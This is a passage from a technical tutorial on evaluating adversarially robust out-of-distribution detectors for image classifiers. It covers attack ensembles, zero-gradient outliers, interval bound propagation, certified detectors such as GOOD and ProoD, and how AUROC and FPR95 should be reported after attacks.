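| Fashion-MNIST | 89.6% | 87.4% | 90.8% |
| ImageNet (30 classes) | 57.0% | 59.4% | 61.8% |
| MVTecAD | 75.1% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| VisA | 73.8% | 74.9% | 71.6% |

The adapted AutoAttack was weaker than PGD on five of the six datasets, even though it includes PGD, probably because its attacks ran for fewer iterations and stopped at a threshold. The A3 column is less certain because the appendix of the COBRA paper gives lower A3 figures for two datasets, 87.4% for Fashion-MNIST and 54.7% for ImageNet. If those are correct, A3 was stronger than PGD on all six.

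RODEO's average AUROC is nearly the same under all three attacks. In the one-class tests, where a single class serves as the inliers, Mirzaei and colleagues report averages over 11 datasets of 63.5% under PGD, 63.8% under AutoAttack and 62.6% under A3. The differences are larger on some individual datasets, such as ImageNet, where the AUROC is 73.5% under PGD and 76.8% under AutoAttack.

An evaluator can ensure that an ensemble of attacks is at least as strong as each of its members by running every attack to its last iteration, computing y · s(x) for all the resulting images, and keeping the image with the highest value for each input. The ensemble should include a PGD run as long as the one reported separately. For every inlier and outlier, y · s(x) is then at least as high under the ensemble as under any single attack, so the ensemble's AUROC can't be higher than any member's.

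## Attacking outliers where the gradient is zero

Attacking the margin helps when a detector's output has rounded to 1, but around some outliers the margin doesn't change with the pixels either. PGD then has no gradient to follow, whichever objective the evaluator chooses. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, designed an attack for these cases. They also trained a detector, GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection), that provably limits the damage any attack on outliers can do.

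### How a layer switches off

Most image classifiers are built from ReLU neurons. Each one computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. If every sum in a layer is negative, the later layers receive only zeros, so the score is constant and its gradient is exactly zero until a perturbation makes at least one sum positive.

Two neurons are enough to show this. Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, with values from 0 to 1, and the detector accepts images with strong contrast:

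h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 0.5)
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁ − 0.5)
v = 20(h₁ + h₂) − 2

The outlier score is 1 − σ(v), where σ is the sigmoid function. For the outlier (0.8, 0.6), the two sums are −0.3 and −0.7, so both neurons output 0, v is −2 and the score is 0.88. A small change to either pixel doesn't change the score, so PGD started at this image computes a gradient of zero and never moves. The evaluator records 0.88, but an attacker with a budget of 0.3 could reach (1.0, 0.3), where h₁ is 0.2, v is 2 and the score is 0.12.

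The gradient is rarely zero around inliers. A classifier that tells cats from dogs has to respond to changes in photographs of cats and dogs, so Bitterwolf and colleagues consider it unlikely to be completely flat around them. But training often encourages flatness around outliers. Outlier Exposure, ACET and GOOD all train a network to give every class the same probability on outliers, which it can do by switching off a layer.

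Distance from the training data doesn't by itself make the gradient zero. Hein and colleagues showed in 2019 that ordinary ReLU networks become very confident in almost every direction far from the data. But when Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) tested GOOD far outside the normal pixel range in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, all the sums in the next-to-last layer were negative and the gradients were exactly zero in every distant region they examined.

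### Choosing where to start

Bitterwolf and colleagues ran Auto-PGD for 500 steps with five random restarts to raise the classifier's confidence (its largest class probability). Restarts help only if at least one of them begins where the gradient is usable, so they put much of their effort into choosing starting points. MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, was the hardest case because most outliers lay in flat regions of the GOOD models.

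The table applies three kinds of start to the two-pixel detector, also with a budget of 0.3.

| Outlier | Clean score | Lowest possible score | Start within 0.01 | Contrast-raising start | Start from another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.3) | 0.50 | 0.0003 | usable gradient | usable gradient | usable gradient |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.88 | 0.12 | zero gradient | usable gradient | usable gradient |
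| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.88 | 0.50 | zero gradient | zero gradient | usable gradient |

The outlier (0.9, 0.3) has a usable gradient, but 39% of PGD's usual random starts for it land in the flat region. On MNIST, large random perturbations likewise moved images into flat regions, where the attack often got stuck. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore limited the random start to 0.01 per pixel. This changed nothing on CIFAR-10, where the whole budget was 0.01.

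A small start can't help an image that is already in a flat region. For MNIST, they added a starting point with the contrast raised as far as the budget allows. Every pixel above 1 − ε becomes 1, and every other pixel drops by ε, stopping at 0. This turns (0.8, 0.6) into (1.0, 0.3), where the first neuron is active. They found that such images were more likely to have nonzero gradients, perhaps because MNIST digits are bright strokes on black. The rule fails on (0.5, 0.5) because both pixels drop to 0.2 and the contrast stays at zero.

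The remaining remedy is to start the attack from images found by attacking other models. Suppose a second detector responds to any difference between the two pixels, however small. An attack on it could turn (0.5, 0.5) into (0.8, 0.2), where the original detector also has a usable gradient. Bitterwolf and colleagues attacked every model from the best images found against all the others, on all their datasets. An evaluator who has only one detector could train an ordinary classifier and attack it to get such images.

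These transferred starts mattered most for CEDA, a method from the same 2019 paper as ACET. CEDA trains a classifier to have low confidence on sample outliers but never attacks them during training. Without the transferred starts, it looked much more robust than it was, probably because attacks starting near the outlier stayed in flat regions, while the images from other models lay outside them. Outlier Exposure behaved very differently, which surprised Bitterwolf and colleagues because its training objective is almost the same as CEDA's. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the training method alone whether testing a detector requires transferred starts.

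### Undoing bad steps

Even an attack with a good starting point can step into a flat region and get stuck there. Bitterwolf and colleagues ran 200 steps of PGD with momentum and backtracking from the contrast-raising and transferred starts. The step size started at 0.1. If a step failed to raise the confidence, the attack undid it and halved the step size. After each successful step, it multiplied the step size by 1.1.

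Flat regions around outliers usually have low confidence, so the attack counts a step into one as a failure and returns to where it still had a gradient. Three failures in a row cut the step size from 0.1 to 0.0125, which is short enough to stay within a narrow region with a usable gradient. The step size grows more slowly, since it takes eight successes to make up for one halving. Without backtracking, Auto-PGD reacts later because its first checkpoint comes after 110 of 500 steps. Bitterwolf and colleagues added backtracking to Auto-PGD as well.

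### Interval bound propagation

Failed attacks can't prove that an outlier is impossible to disguise, since a better start might succeed. Interval bound propagation (IBP) instead computes a limit that no image within the budget can exceed. It tracks a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network:

1. Each pixel x_i gets the interval from x_i − ε to x_i + ε, cut off at 0 and 1.
2. For the upper limit of a weighted sum, IBP combines positive weights with the inputs' upper limits and negative weights with their lower limits. For the lower limit, it does the reverse.
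3. It applies the ReLU to both limits and passes them to the next layer.
4. At the output, it converts the limits on the logits into an upper limit on the confidence.

In the notation of Meinke and colleagues, with W₊ for the positive weights and W₋ for the negative ones, a layer's limits are

upper = ReLU(W₊ · upper_prev + W₋ · lower_prev + b)
lower = ReLU(W₊ · lower_prev + W₋ · upper_prev + b).

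For the outlier (0.8, 0.6), the pixel intervals are [0.5, 1.0] and [0.3, 0.9]. The first neuron's sum lies between −0.9 and 0.2, so its output is between 0 and 0.2. The second neuron's sum is at most −0.1, so its output is 0. So v is at most 2 and the outlier score is at least 0.12, which is the score the best attack reaches.

For (0.5, 0.5), the limit is too pessimistic. Both pixels can range from 0.2 to 0.8, so each neuron's output can be as high as 0.1. IBP adds these two maxima, gets v ≤ 2 and again guarantees a score of only 0.12. But the two neurons can't be active in the same image, because each pixel would have to be brighter than the other, so the true minimum score is 0.50. In a deep network, such errors can grow from layer to layer until the limit is useless.

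With K classes, the last step uses differences between logits. If D_kl is the upper limit on z_k − z_l, then

confidence ≤ max_k 1 / Σ_l exp(−D_kl).

For one CIFAR-100 photograph of a chimpanzee, this formula guarantees that a GOOD model trained on CIFAR-10 has a confidence below 22.7% on every image within 0.01 of it, so the outlier score can't fall below 0.773 on those images.

GOOD gets such low limits by minimizing them during training. The GOOD80 version does this for the 80% of sample outliers in each batch that are easiest to bound, and uses the other 20% unperturbed. It makes this exception because some of the sample outliers show CIFAR-10 classes, and forcing low confidence all around those images would also lower the confidence on inliers.

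### A guaranteed AUROC

To compute a guaranteed AUROC, an evaluator replaces each outlier's score with its guaranteed minimum and leaves the inliers unaltered. An attack gives a limit from the other side, because the worst perturbation must be at least as damaging as the one it found. Therefore

guaranteed AUROC ≤ true worst-case AUROC ≤ attacked AUROC.

In the earlier five-input example, suppose an attack lowers the scores of the two house-number images to 0.28 and 0.50, while IBP guarantees only that they stay at or above 0.08 and 0.40. The AUROC under attack is 83%, the guaranteed AUROC is 50%, and the true worst case lies between them.

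Bitterwolf and colleagues report the following AUROCs for CIFAR-10 inliers and CIFAR-100 outliers, with only the outliers attacked and ε = 0.01.

| Detector | Clean | Attacked | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0% |
| CEDA | 91.8% | 31.9% | 0% |
| ACET | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0% |
| GOOD80 | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| GOOD100 | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

They attacked 1,000 outliers but computed the guarantees on the full test set, so sampling error may shift the two limits slightly relative to each other.

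GOOD80 has a higher worst-case AUROC than Outlier Exposure. It is at least 42.3% for GOOD80 and at most 11.0% for Outlier Exposure, and a stronger attack could only widen the difference.

ACET's worst case could be anywhere from 0% to 74.5%. Its guarantee is 0% because IBP could not rule out a confidence near 100% for the outliers, which doesn't show that ACET fails under attack. The limits may be too loose for a network that was not trained to keep them tight. The 74.5% may be too high because the attack was too weak, a possibility Bitterwolf and colleagues admit despite the effort they put into it. ACET could therefore be much more robust than GOOD80, or less robust.

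Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021) give evidence in *Make Sure You're Unsure* that a guarantee of zero can come from a loose limit. They tested three networks that use dropout (randomly switching off neurons), also with CIFAR-10 inliers and CIFAR-100 outliers but with a budget of only 0.001. Simple bound propagation guaranteed an AUROC of 0% for all three. A more careful method raised the guarantees to between 25.6% and 29.5% without changing the networks. The attacked AUROCs ranged from 60.9% to 67.4%, still far above the guarantees.

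Meinke and colleagues found that ACET's AUROC under attack varied widely between models, so a good result for one ACET model is weak evidence about another. They attacked ACET models that other researchers had trained, using the same budget of 0.01. The CIFAR-10 model had an AUROC of 80.5% against CIFAR-100, but the CIFAR-100 model had only 0.2% against CIFAR-10. When they retrained ACET for CIFAR-10 with a different architecture and different sample outliers, its AUROC under attack was only 4.0%.

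A detector can have a narrow gap and still perform poorly. GOOD100, which minimizes the limits for all the sample outliers, has a gap of half a point, but its clean AUROC is 70.0%. It does much better when the inliers are easier to tell apart from everything else. With SVHN house numbers as inliers, CIFAR-100 as outliers and a budget of 0.03, its attacked AUROC is 97.7% and its guaranteed AUROC is 97.3%. Certified training can also leave a wide gap. With MNIST digits as inliers, handwritten letters as outliers and a budget of 0.3, the attacked AUROC is 53.8% and the guaranteed AUROC is 3.3%.

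### Later certified detectors

GOOD needs one network to classify images well and also have tight limits, and these aims conflict. Meinke and colleagues divide the work in their detector ProoD. An ordinary classifier sorts the inliers into classes, and a small discriminator, trained with IBP, estimates the probability p_in(x) that the image is an inlier. ProoD combines them as

p(y | x) = p_in(x) · p_class(y | x) + (1 − p_in(x)) / K.

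When the discriminator gives an image x a low probability p_in(x) of being an inlier, all K classes get nearly the same probability. Even if an attack raises the classifier's probability for one class to 1, the overall confidence can't exceed 1/K + (1 − 1/K) · p_in(x). With ten classes and a guarantee that p_in stays below 0.2, the confidence stays below 0.28. The classifier can have any architecture because only the discriminator needs IBP.

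ProoD considerably narrows the gap between attacked and guaranteed AUROC. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 at ε = 0.01, its AUROC is 89.8% on clean images, 46.8% under attack and 46.1% guaranteed. Its classification accuracy is 95.0%, about the same as Outlier Exposure's. The gap is at most 1.4 points on the four outlier sets in the main CIFAR-10 comparison, so a stronger attack could not lower those results by more than that. But for outliers made of uniform random noise, the guaranteed AUROC is 35.0% and the attacked AUROC is 94.7%. Meinke and colleagues suspect that a stronger attack might lower the attacked figure much further.

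A guaranteed AUROC of 46.1% is still slightly worse than random guessing. The result is even weaker at a fixed threshold, where ProoD's FPR95 rises from 48.0% on clean CIFAR-100 outliers to 99.7% on attacked ones. Azizmalayeri and colleagues concluded in 2022 that certified detectors could not compete with adversarially trained ones at the usual budget of 8/255. ProoD's guaranteed AUROC at that budget is 39.2%, although its developers trained it only for a budget of 0.01.

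Meinke and colleagues also attacked the published GOOD80 model again, and the result shows how much the choice of attack matters. They ran Auto-PGD, Square Attack and backtracking PGD, the last from seven starting points: the image with its contrast reduced, three random points within the budget and three copies with a tiny amount of noise. The attacked AUROC was 63.9%, compared with 48.2% in the original study, while the guarantee was almost unchanged at 42.5%. Different test images may explain a small part of the increase, and the lack of starting images from attacks on other models may explain more. An attack on GOOD also has to raise the confidence in what Meinke and colleagues call "an essentially random class", so a run may target the wrong class.

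Adding an uncertified defence can widen the gap again. In *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) placed a denoiser in front of ProoD's classifier, which adds random noise to the image and then removes it before classification. They called the combination DISTRO and compared it with ProoD on CIFAR-10, averaging over several outlier sets at ε = 0.01.

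| Detector | Clean | Attacked | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProoD | 98.7% | 64.2% | 59.6% |
| DISTRO | 98.7% | 83.2% | 59.5% |

The guarantee barely changed because it depends only on the discriminator, which receives the image without denoising. The 19-point gain under attack may be partly real, but Franco and colleagues point out that the denoiser's randomness makes gradients noisier and standard attacks much less effective, so the gain may also reflect a weaker attack.

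Franco and colleagues also offer a certificate for ℓ2 budgets that works with any classifier. The method averages the classifier's probabilities over many copies of the image with added noise of standard deviation σ. A perturbation of ℓ2 length r can then change an averaged probability by at most about 0.8 · r/σ. The certificate applies to the averaged classifier, not the original one. It holds only with high probability, because the evaluator estimates the average from 10,000 noisy copies per image.

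This certificate can't replace the ℓ∞ guarantee. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 on a CIFAR-10 image allows an ℓ2 length of up to 0.55. With σ = 0.12, the formula would then allow a probability to rise by 3.7, which is no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. The ℓ2 "guaranteed" AUROC of 89.0% that Franco and colleagues report for DISTRO isn't a lower bound on the worst-case AUROC either, because they set the confidence to 0 for every image that the method fails to certify, and 0 is the best possible value for an outlier.

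*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) introduces ROSS, a detector that also relies on noisy copies of an image. ROSS scores each copy and takes the median. It then rates the image as more normal if the median already suggests an inlier and the scores vary little. Stoica and colleagues report AUROCs up to 40 points higher than those of earlier methods, both under attacks that raise the score and under attacks that lower it. They argue that ROSS resists gradient attacks because it computes the median and the variation without gradients. But an attacker can still differentiate the score of each noisy copy and average the results. The reported AUROCs were measured under specific attacks, so they are only upper bounds on the worst-case AUROC.

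GOOD and ProoD guarantee nothing when the attacker alters inliers. A limit on how far any score can move would cover both groups. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) derives such a guarantee for confidence scores that separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones, and the same argument works for outlier scores. If no allowed perturbation moves a score by more than γ, an outlier that leads an inlier by more than 2γ stays ahead when both are attacked. The AUROC is then at least

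P(lead > 2γ) + ½ P(lead = 2γ).

In the five-input example with γ = 0.10, four of the six pairs have a large enough lead, which guarantees 67%. The attack with the correct signs reached exactly that figure. None of the confidence scores tested in the paper had a small enough γ for a useful guarantee.

One way to obtain γ is to build a network whose output can change at most L times as fast as its input, which gives γ = Lε. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on such networks, explains that they provide the guarantee in a single forward pass. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses the same idea for the related task of detecting adversarial examples. Its full certificate requires the exact value of L for the whole network. Where L can only be estimated, the certificate depends on the estimate being high enough.

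A certificate may also cover only one kind of error. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) certifies a limit on false alarms for WARDEN, a detector that keeps updating itself on new inputs. In a stress test, the attacker moved the outliers' internal features three quarters of the way towards those of the nearest inliers, a much larger change than a small pixel budget is meant to allow. The certificate held, and the average false-alarm rate fell from 5.8% to 4.5%, but the share of outliers that WARDEN caught fell from 61.5% to 0.4%.

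## Measuring detection after the attack

After the attack, the evaluator has one score for each image and must use these scores to measure how much the attack worsened detection. Most calculations in this section use a hypothetical detector. Its scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for inliers and 4 for outliers. An attack can move any score by 3 in either direction.

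If d is the distance between the two means, the AUROC is

AUROC = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The √2 appears because the difference between two independent scores varies more than either score alone.

| Condition | Inlier mean | Outlier mean | d | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 4 | 4 | 99.8% |
| Inliers attacked | 3 | 4 | 1 | 76.0% |
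| Outliers attacked | 0 | 1 | 1 | 76.0% |
| Both attacked | 3 | 1 | −2 | 7.9% |

### Why every score should move as far as possible

With n inliers and m outliers, the AUROC is an average over all pairs:

AUROC = (1/nm) Σ h(s_out − s_in).

Here h is 1 if the outlier has the higher score, ½ if the scores are equal and 0 otherwise. Raising an inlier's score reduces the difference in every pair that contains it and doesn't change the other pairs. Reducing the difference never increases h, so the AUROC can't rise. The same holds when an outlier's score falls.

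The attacker can therefore perturb each image separately. Raising every inlier's score and lowering every outlier's score as far as the budget allows gives the lowest possible AUROC and the highest possible FPR95. FPR95 is highest because raising inlier scores can only raise the threshold that accepts 95% of inliers, and lowering outlier scores can only bring more outliers below it.

This argument assumes that an image's score depends on that image alone. The assumption fails for OpenGAN, a detector that learns to tell real inliers from outliers and generated images. Azizmalayeri and colleagues point out that OpenGAN's developers evaluate it in training mode, in which information leaks between the images of a batch, so changing one image can change the scores of others. They followed this practice when they tested OpenGAN but ran their own detector, ATD, in test mode.

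If an attack stops at the threshold, as standard AutoAttack does, the measured AUROC will be too high. Suppose the threshold is 1.645, which accepts 95% of clean inliers, and the attacker alters only outliers. A full-strength attack brings 74% of outliers below the threshold and lowers the AUROC to 76.0%. An attack that stops once an outlier is just below 1.645 also gets 74% of them accepted, but the AUROC stays at about 96% because most of these outliers still score above 95% of the inliers. Stopping early is harmless only if the evaluator reports just the error rates at that threshold.

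### Fixing or resetting the threshold

An evaluator who reports error rates must decide whether to reset the threshold after the attack. The table compares a threshold fixed on clean inliers with one reset to accept 95% of attacked inliers.

| Threshold | Clean inliers flagged | Attacked inliers flagged | Clean outliers missed | Attacked outliers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1.645 | 5% | 91% | 0.9% | 74% |
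| Reset to 4.645 | almost 0% | 5% | 74% | 99.99% |

The fixed threshold matches an ordinary deployment, where the operator chooses the threshold from normal data before any attack and has no labels for the attacked images that would allow a correction. In this example, an attacker could cause false alarms on nine out of ten inliers and get three out of four outliers accepted.

Resetting the threshold simulates an operator who expects attacks on inliers, runs such an attack on a validation set and sets the threshold accordingly. This can be a reasonable policy if false alarms do serious harm. However, the operator then has to use the higher threshold even when there is no attack, so the detector misses 74% of unaltered outliers. An evaluation that resets the threshold should also report this miss rate.

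Averaging the two error rates can make resetting the threshold look better than it is. Chen and colleagues measure error as the average of the false alarm and miss rates. When both groups are attacked, resetting lowers this average from 83% at the fixed threshold to 52%, which is still worse than the 50% error of a detector that accepts every image.

Code that computes FPR95 from attacked scores silently resets the threshold, because FPR95 is defined at the threshold that accepts 95% of the inliers supplied. If the attacker alters only outliers, the reset has no effect, and the FPR95 of 74% is the miss rate the operator would see. If the attacker alters only inliers, FPR95 is again 74%, but a detector that kept its original threshold would miss only 0.9% of outliers and raise false alarms on 91% of inliers. FPR95 then shows a high miss rate when the operator would mainly see false alarms.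 A test that attacks inliers should therefore also report the false-alarm rate at the threshold chosen on clean data.

### Reporting FPR95 beside AUROC

AUROC can change much less than a detector's error rate at the thresholds people use. In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025), Li, Chang and Chen tested their detector SaGD on CIFAR-10 with PGD at several budgets. SaGD scores an image by its distance from one of its nearest neighbours among the training images. At a budget of 16/255, its FPR95 doubled while its AUROC fell by only 6.72 percentage points. Li and colleagues conclude that evaluations should include FPR95, which Azizmalayeri and colleagues had left out.

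One modest shift in the scores can explain both the small drop in AUROC and the doubling of FPR95. If SaGD's scores were normal with equal spread, its clean AUROC of 95.8% would correspond to a distance d of 2.44 and an FPR95 of 21%, close to the 22.5% that Li and colleagues measured. A 6.72-point fall in AUROC would reduce d to 1.74 and raise FPR95 to 46%. AUROC changes less because it also counts the many pairs in which the outlier scored high enough above the inlier to stay ahead after the shift.

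When an attack is very damaging, FPR95 differs little between detectors because it is already close to 100%. With both groups attacked, the invented detector has an FPR95 of 99.99% and an AUROC of 7.9%. Another detector whose scores moved by only 2.5 would have a similar FPR95, 99.6%, but an AUROC of 24%.

### Why reversing a bad detector doesn't help

An AUROC of 7.9% means that attacked inliers usually score higher than attacked outliers. If the operator reversed the rule and flagged low scores instead, the detector would have an AUROC of 92.1% on these same attacked images.

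The attacker would respond by reversing the attack. The reversed detector ranks only 0.2% of pairs correctly on clean images, and an attack can't raise that figure, by the argument above. When the attack pushes both inliers and outliers in the new direction, the distance between their means becomes −10 and the AUROC is practically zero. Even without the reversed attack, the detector would fail on ordinary images, and the operator couldn't reverse it for altered images alone because they can't tell which images are altered.

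Real detectors can give even more extreme results. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance as its outlier score. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 99.5% on clean images and 0.0% when both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images were attacked at 8/255. Reversing the score's sign would raise the AUROC to nearly 100% on those attacked images but lower it to 0.5% on clean ones. An AUROC below 50% on clean data would suggest a sign error, but after an attack it shows how far the attacker moved the scores.

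### Comparing one-sided and two-sided results

A two-sided attack moves both groups towards each other, so Azizmalayeri and colleagues say that it effectively doubles the budget. In the example, attacking one group reduces the distance from 4 to 1, and attacking both reduces it to −2. The AUROC is 76.0% against an attacker who can alter only outliers and 7.9% against one who can alter both groups. A reader who mistook the 7.9% for a one-sided result would wrongly conclude that altering only outliers defeats the detector almost completely.

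For normal scores with equal spread, the clean result and the two one-sided results determine the two-sided one:

Φ⁻¹(both) = Φ⁻¹(inliers) + Φ⁻¹(outliers) − Φ⁻¹(clean).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts each AUROC back into a distance divided by √2. The table compares the formula's predictions with the CIFAR-10 measurements of Azizmalayeri and colleagues. The two agree surprisingly well. HAT is a form of adversarial training designed to lose less accuracy on clean images.

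| Detector | Clean | Inliers attacked | Outliers attacked | Both, predicted | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 68.8% | 69.3% |
| HAT, relative Mahalanobis distance | 87.8% | 60.2% | 60.6% | 26.2% | 25.8% |
| ALOE, maximum softmax probability | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 31.3% | 28.7% |

The close match may be partly luck, because these AUROCs are averages over eight outlier sets and the real scores may not be normally distributed. Still, it suggests that two ordinary one-sided losses, added together, are often enough to explain a very low two-sided AUROC. The HAT detector does better than chance against either one-sided attack, even though its two-sided AUROC is only 25.8%.

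A two-sided result close to the one-sided results also needs an explanation. For SaGD, Li and colleagues report an average AUROC of 95.8% on clean images, 95.7% with only inliers attacked, and 94.8% with both groups attacked. The attacks must have changed the scores very little, either because the detector is robust or because the attacks were weak. The AUROCs alone can't show which.

AUROC also can't show whether an attack moved the inlier scores or the outlier scores, since both one-sided attacks on the invented detector give 76.0%. Histograms of the scores show each group's shift separately. Azizmalayeri and colleagues plot them for two detectors before and after each attack, and both groups shift by a large amount.

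### Tied scores

Attacks can create ties by pushing many scores to a value where the computer rounds them to the same number. Giving half credit for each tie, the usual rule, means that a detector with the same score for every image gets an AUROC of 50%. Bitterwolf and colleagues object that such a detector has not distinguished anything. They define a conservative AUROC that gives no credit for ties:

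conservative AUROC = P(outlier score > inlier score).

Suppose an attack makes a classifier so confident about every outlier that all the outlier scores round to 0. If 80% of the inlier scores also round to 0 and the rest are higher, the ordinary AUROC, which gives half credit for ties, is 40%, even though no outlier scores above an inlier. The conservative AUROC gives no credit for ties, so it is 0%. Megyeri's written definition gives full credit for ties and, taken literally, would produce 80%.

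Giving half credit for ties is fair if the operator can break them by tossing a coin, but it can make a complete failure look like a partial one. Bitterwolf and colleagues found no difference between results with and without half credit for the models in their paper, though they had come across other models whose scores became indistinguishable after rounding. An evaluator can compute both results and investigate if they differ. Saving the margin instead of the rounded probability removes many of the ties.

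### Combining several attacks

As with the ensembles described earlier, the evaluator should keep the most damaging score for each image across all attacks, as Bitterwolf and colleagues do for outliers. This is a stronger test than taking the lowest of the attacks' AUROCs. Suppose one attack moves the scores of half the outliers by 3 and fails on the rest, and another does the same to the other half. Each attack alone gives an AUROC of 87.9%, so the lowest is also 87.9%. Keeping the worse score for each outlier gives 76.0%, which is what an attacker who can try both would achieve.

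Averaging results across conditions is even less informative, because the average depends on which conditions are chosen, and adding a weak attack raises it. The main comparison in the SaGD paper averages each detector's results over clean images and five attacks. In the example, the average over clean images and both attacks would be 92%.

### Choosing among detection scores

Megyeri summarizes the choice among a network's possible detection scores with a minimax AUROC:

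minimax AUROC = max over detection scores of (min over attacked scores of AUROC).

The evaluator finds the most damaging attack on each detection score, then picks the score with the highest worst-case AUROC. In Megyeri's earlier matrix of attacks and detectors, the extra-class probability does best, with a minimax AUROC of 56.3%. The evaluator finds the worst attacks before picking a score because the operator must commit to a score before the attacker chooses a target.

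Megyeri calculates the minimax value separately for each outlier set and then averages the results, which can overstate detection performance. Suppose one score has worst-case AUROCs of 60% and 40% on two outlier sets, and another has 40% and 60%. The minimax value is 60% on each set, so the average is 60%, but either score alone averages 50%. An operator who doesn't know which outliers will arrive can't switch scores to suit them. Choosing one score on validation data and keeping it for every test set would be fairer.

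### How many images to attack

Strong attacks take a lot of computation, so evaluators often attack only part of the test set. Bitterwolf and colleagues attacked at most 1,000 outliers per dataset, and their set of classroom photographs contains only 300. Megyeri used 1,000 inliers and 1,000 outliers.

For the invented detector with one group attacked, the AUROC of 76.0% has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points with 1,000 images in each group. The standard error rises to 1.6 points with only 300 outliers, and to 3.3 with 100 images in each group. If evaluators test two detectors on separate samples with 1,000 images per group, a difference of less than about 3 points could easily be due to chance. Testing both detectors on the same images usually makes the difference less uncertain, because part of the sampling error cancels.

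FPR95 is noisier than AUROC because its threshold depends on the few inliers with the highest scores. In the example, with 1,000 images in each group and only outliers attacked, FPR95 has a standard error of about 2.6 points.

The expected AUROC doesn't depend on the ratio of inliers to outliers, since it compares one random member of each group. Megyeri chose groups of equal size, believing that AUROC is sensitive to imbalance. A small group does make the estimate less precise, which is reason enough to avoid one.

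Sampling error can make a detector look better or worse than it is, but an attack that fails to find the worst perturbation can only make it look better. Attacking more images doesn't correct the second error.

### Outlier classes that an average hides

An average over outlier sets can hide kinds of outliers that the detector rarely catches. Megyeri treated each class in the test data as a separate outlier set and attacked both groups. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the largest network, trained on a broad collection of sample outliers, had an average AUROC of 65% over 13 sets. Results ranged from 54% for smoothed synthetic noise to 98% for uniform noise.

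The average also depends on how the evaluator divides the data into sets. Ten of the 13 sets are the digits 0 to 9 from SVHN, with AUROCs between 57% and 73%. Counting SVHN as one set raises the average from 65% to 71%.

Training the same network on synthetic noise gave an average AUROC of 53%. Its AUROC was 99% on the kind of noise it had trained on, but 25% on uniform noise and 29% on the broad collection of images, both worse than guessing.

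Many animal classes remain difficult to detect as outliers. Megyeri tested networks that classify CIFAR-10 on all 100 CIFAR-100 classes. The best networks had AUROCs of at least 70% on most classes of flowers, food containers and household electrical devices. For most classes of large carnivores, small mammals, reptiles and several other animal groups, the AUROC stayed close to 50%, even with larger networks. The networks often mistook these animals for similar CIFAR-10 classes, such as cats, dogs or frogs. Similarity doesn't explain every error, because they also mistook aquatic mammals for airplanes, ships and birds.

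Even results for a group of related classes can mask poor detection of one class. The networks detected most fruit and vegetables well but often misclassified mushrooms as frogs, and among the classes of people, they confused babies with dogs.

Fish, insects and trees were easier to detect in the ℓ2 experiments than in the ℓ∞ ones. Megyeri suggests that training against ℓ2 attacks generalizes better to new outliers. However, the ℓ2 attacks may simply have been weaker, since their budget was 0.5, while the ℓ∞ budget allows an ℓ2 distance of up to 1.74.

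A weak class matters more when the attacker can choose the outlier, because the attacker will then send only images from that class. Suppose the invented detector faces ten equally common classes of outliers, nine with a mean score of 4 and one with a mean of 2. When the attacker alters only outliers, the average AUROC is 71%, but the AUROC for the weak class is 24%, and the detector misses 99.6% of that class with its threshold fixed at 1.645.

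## Attacking a classifier and its detector at the same time

Many systems classify an input only if a detector accepts it. To get a wrong answer from such a system, an attacker needs one perturbation that both changes the label and keeps the outlier score below the threshold. For example, an attack on an image of a cat fails if the classifier labels the image "dog" but the detector flags it, because the system then gives no answer. The attack also fails if the detector accepts the image but the classifier still labels it "cat".

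The joint success rate measures how often an attack meets both conditions. The evaluator first chooses a threshold λ_N that flags N% of clean images, then attacks each image x of class y and computes

joint success at N% = share of images with class(x + δ) ≠ y and s(x + δ) < λ_N.

*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) reports a stricter version, in which the classifier must give a wrong class chosen in advance. It uses detector thresholds that flag 5% and 50% of clean images. The 50% threshold would be impractical to deploy, but an altered image passes it only if the detector scores it as more normal than the median clean image.

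Separate success rates against the classifier and the detector can't replace the joint rate. If an attack changes the labels of 60% of the images and the detector accepts 60% of them, the joint success rate could be from 20% to 60%, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

### Ten detectors that failed

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them. These detectors were meant to flag inliers altered to fool the classifier. Detecting such inliers is the second meaning of robustness described earlier.

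Carlini and Wagner considered three attackers: one who doesn't know there is a detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows its design but has to train a substitute to attack. Six of the ten detectors they tested did much worse than their developers had reported, even against the attacker who didn't know about them. One of the six, a network that reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of the images altered by simple attacks such as FGSM. Against a stronger attack, it caught 81% and flagged 28% of clean images.

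The stronger attack looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier choose a target class t. It minimizes

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max(max_(i≠t) z_i − z_t, −κ),

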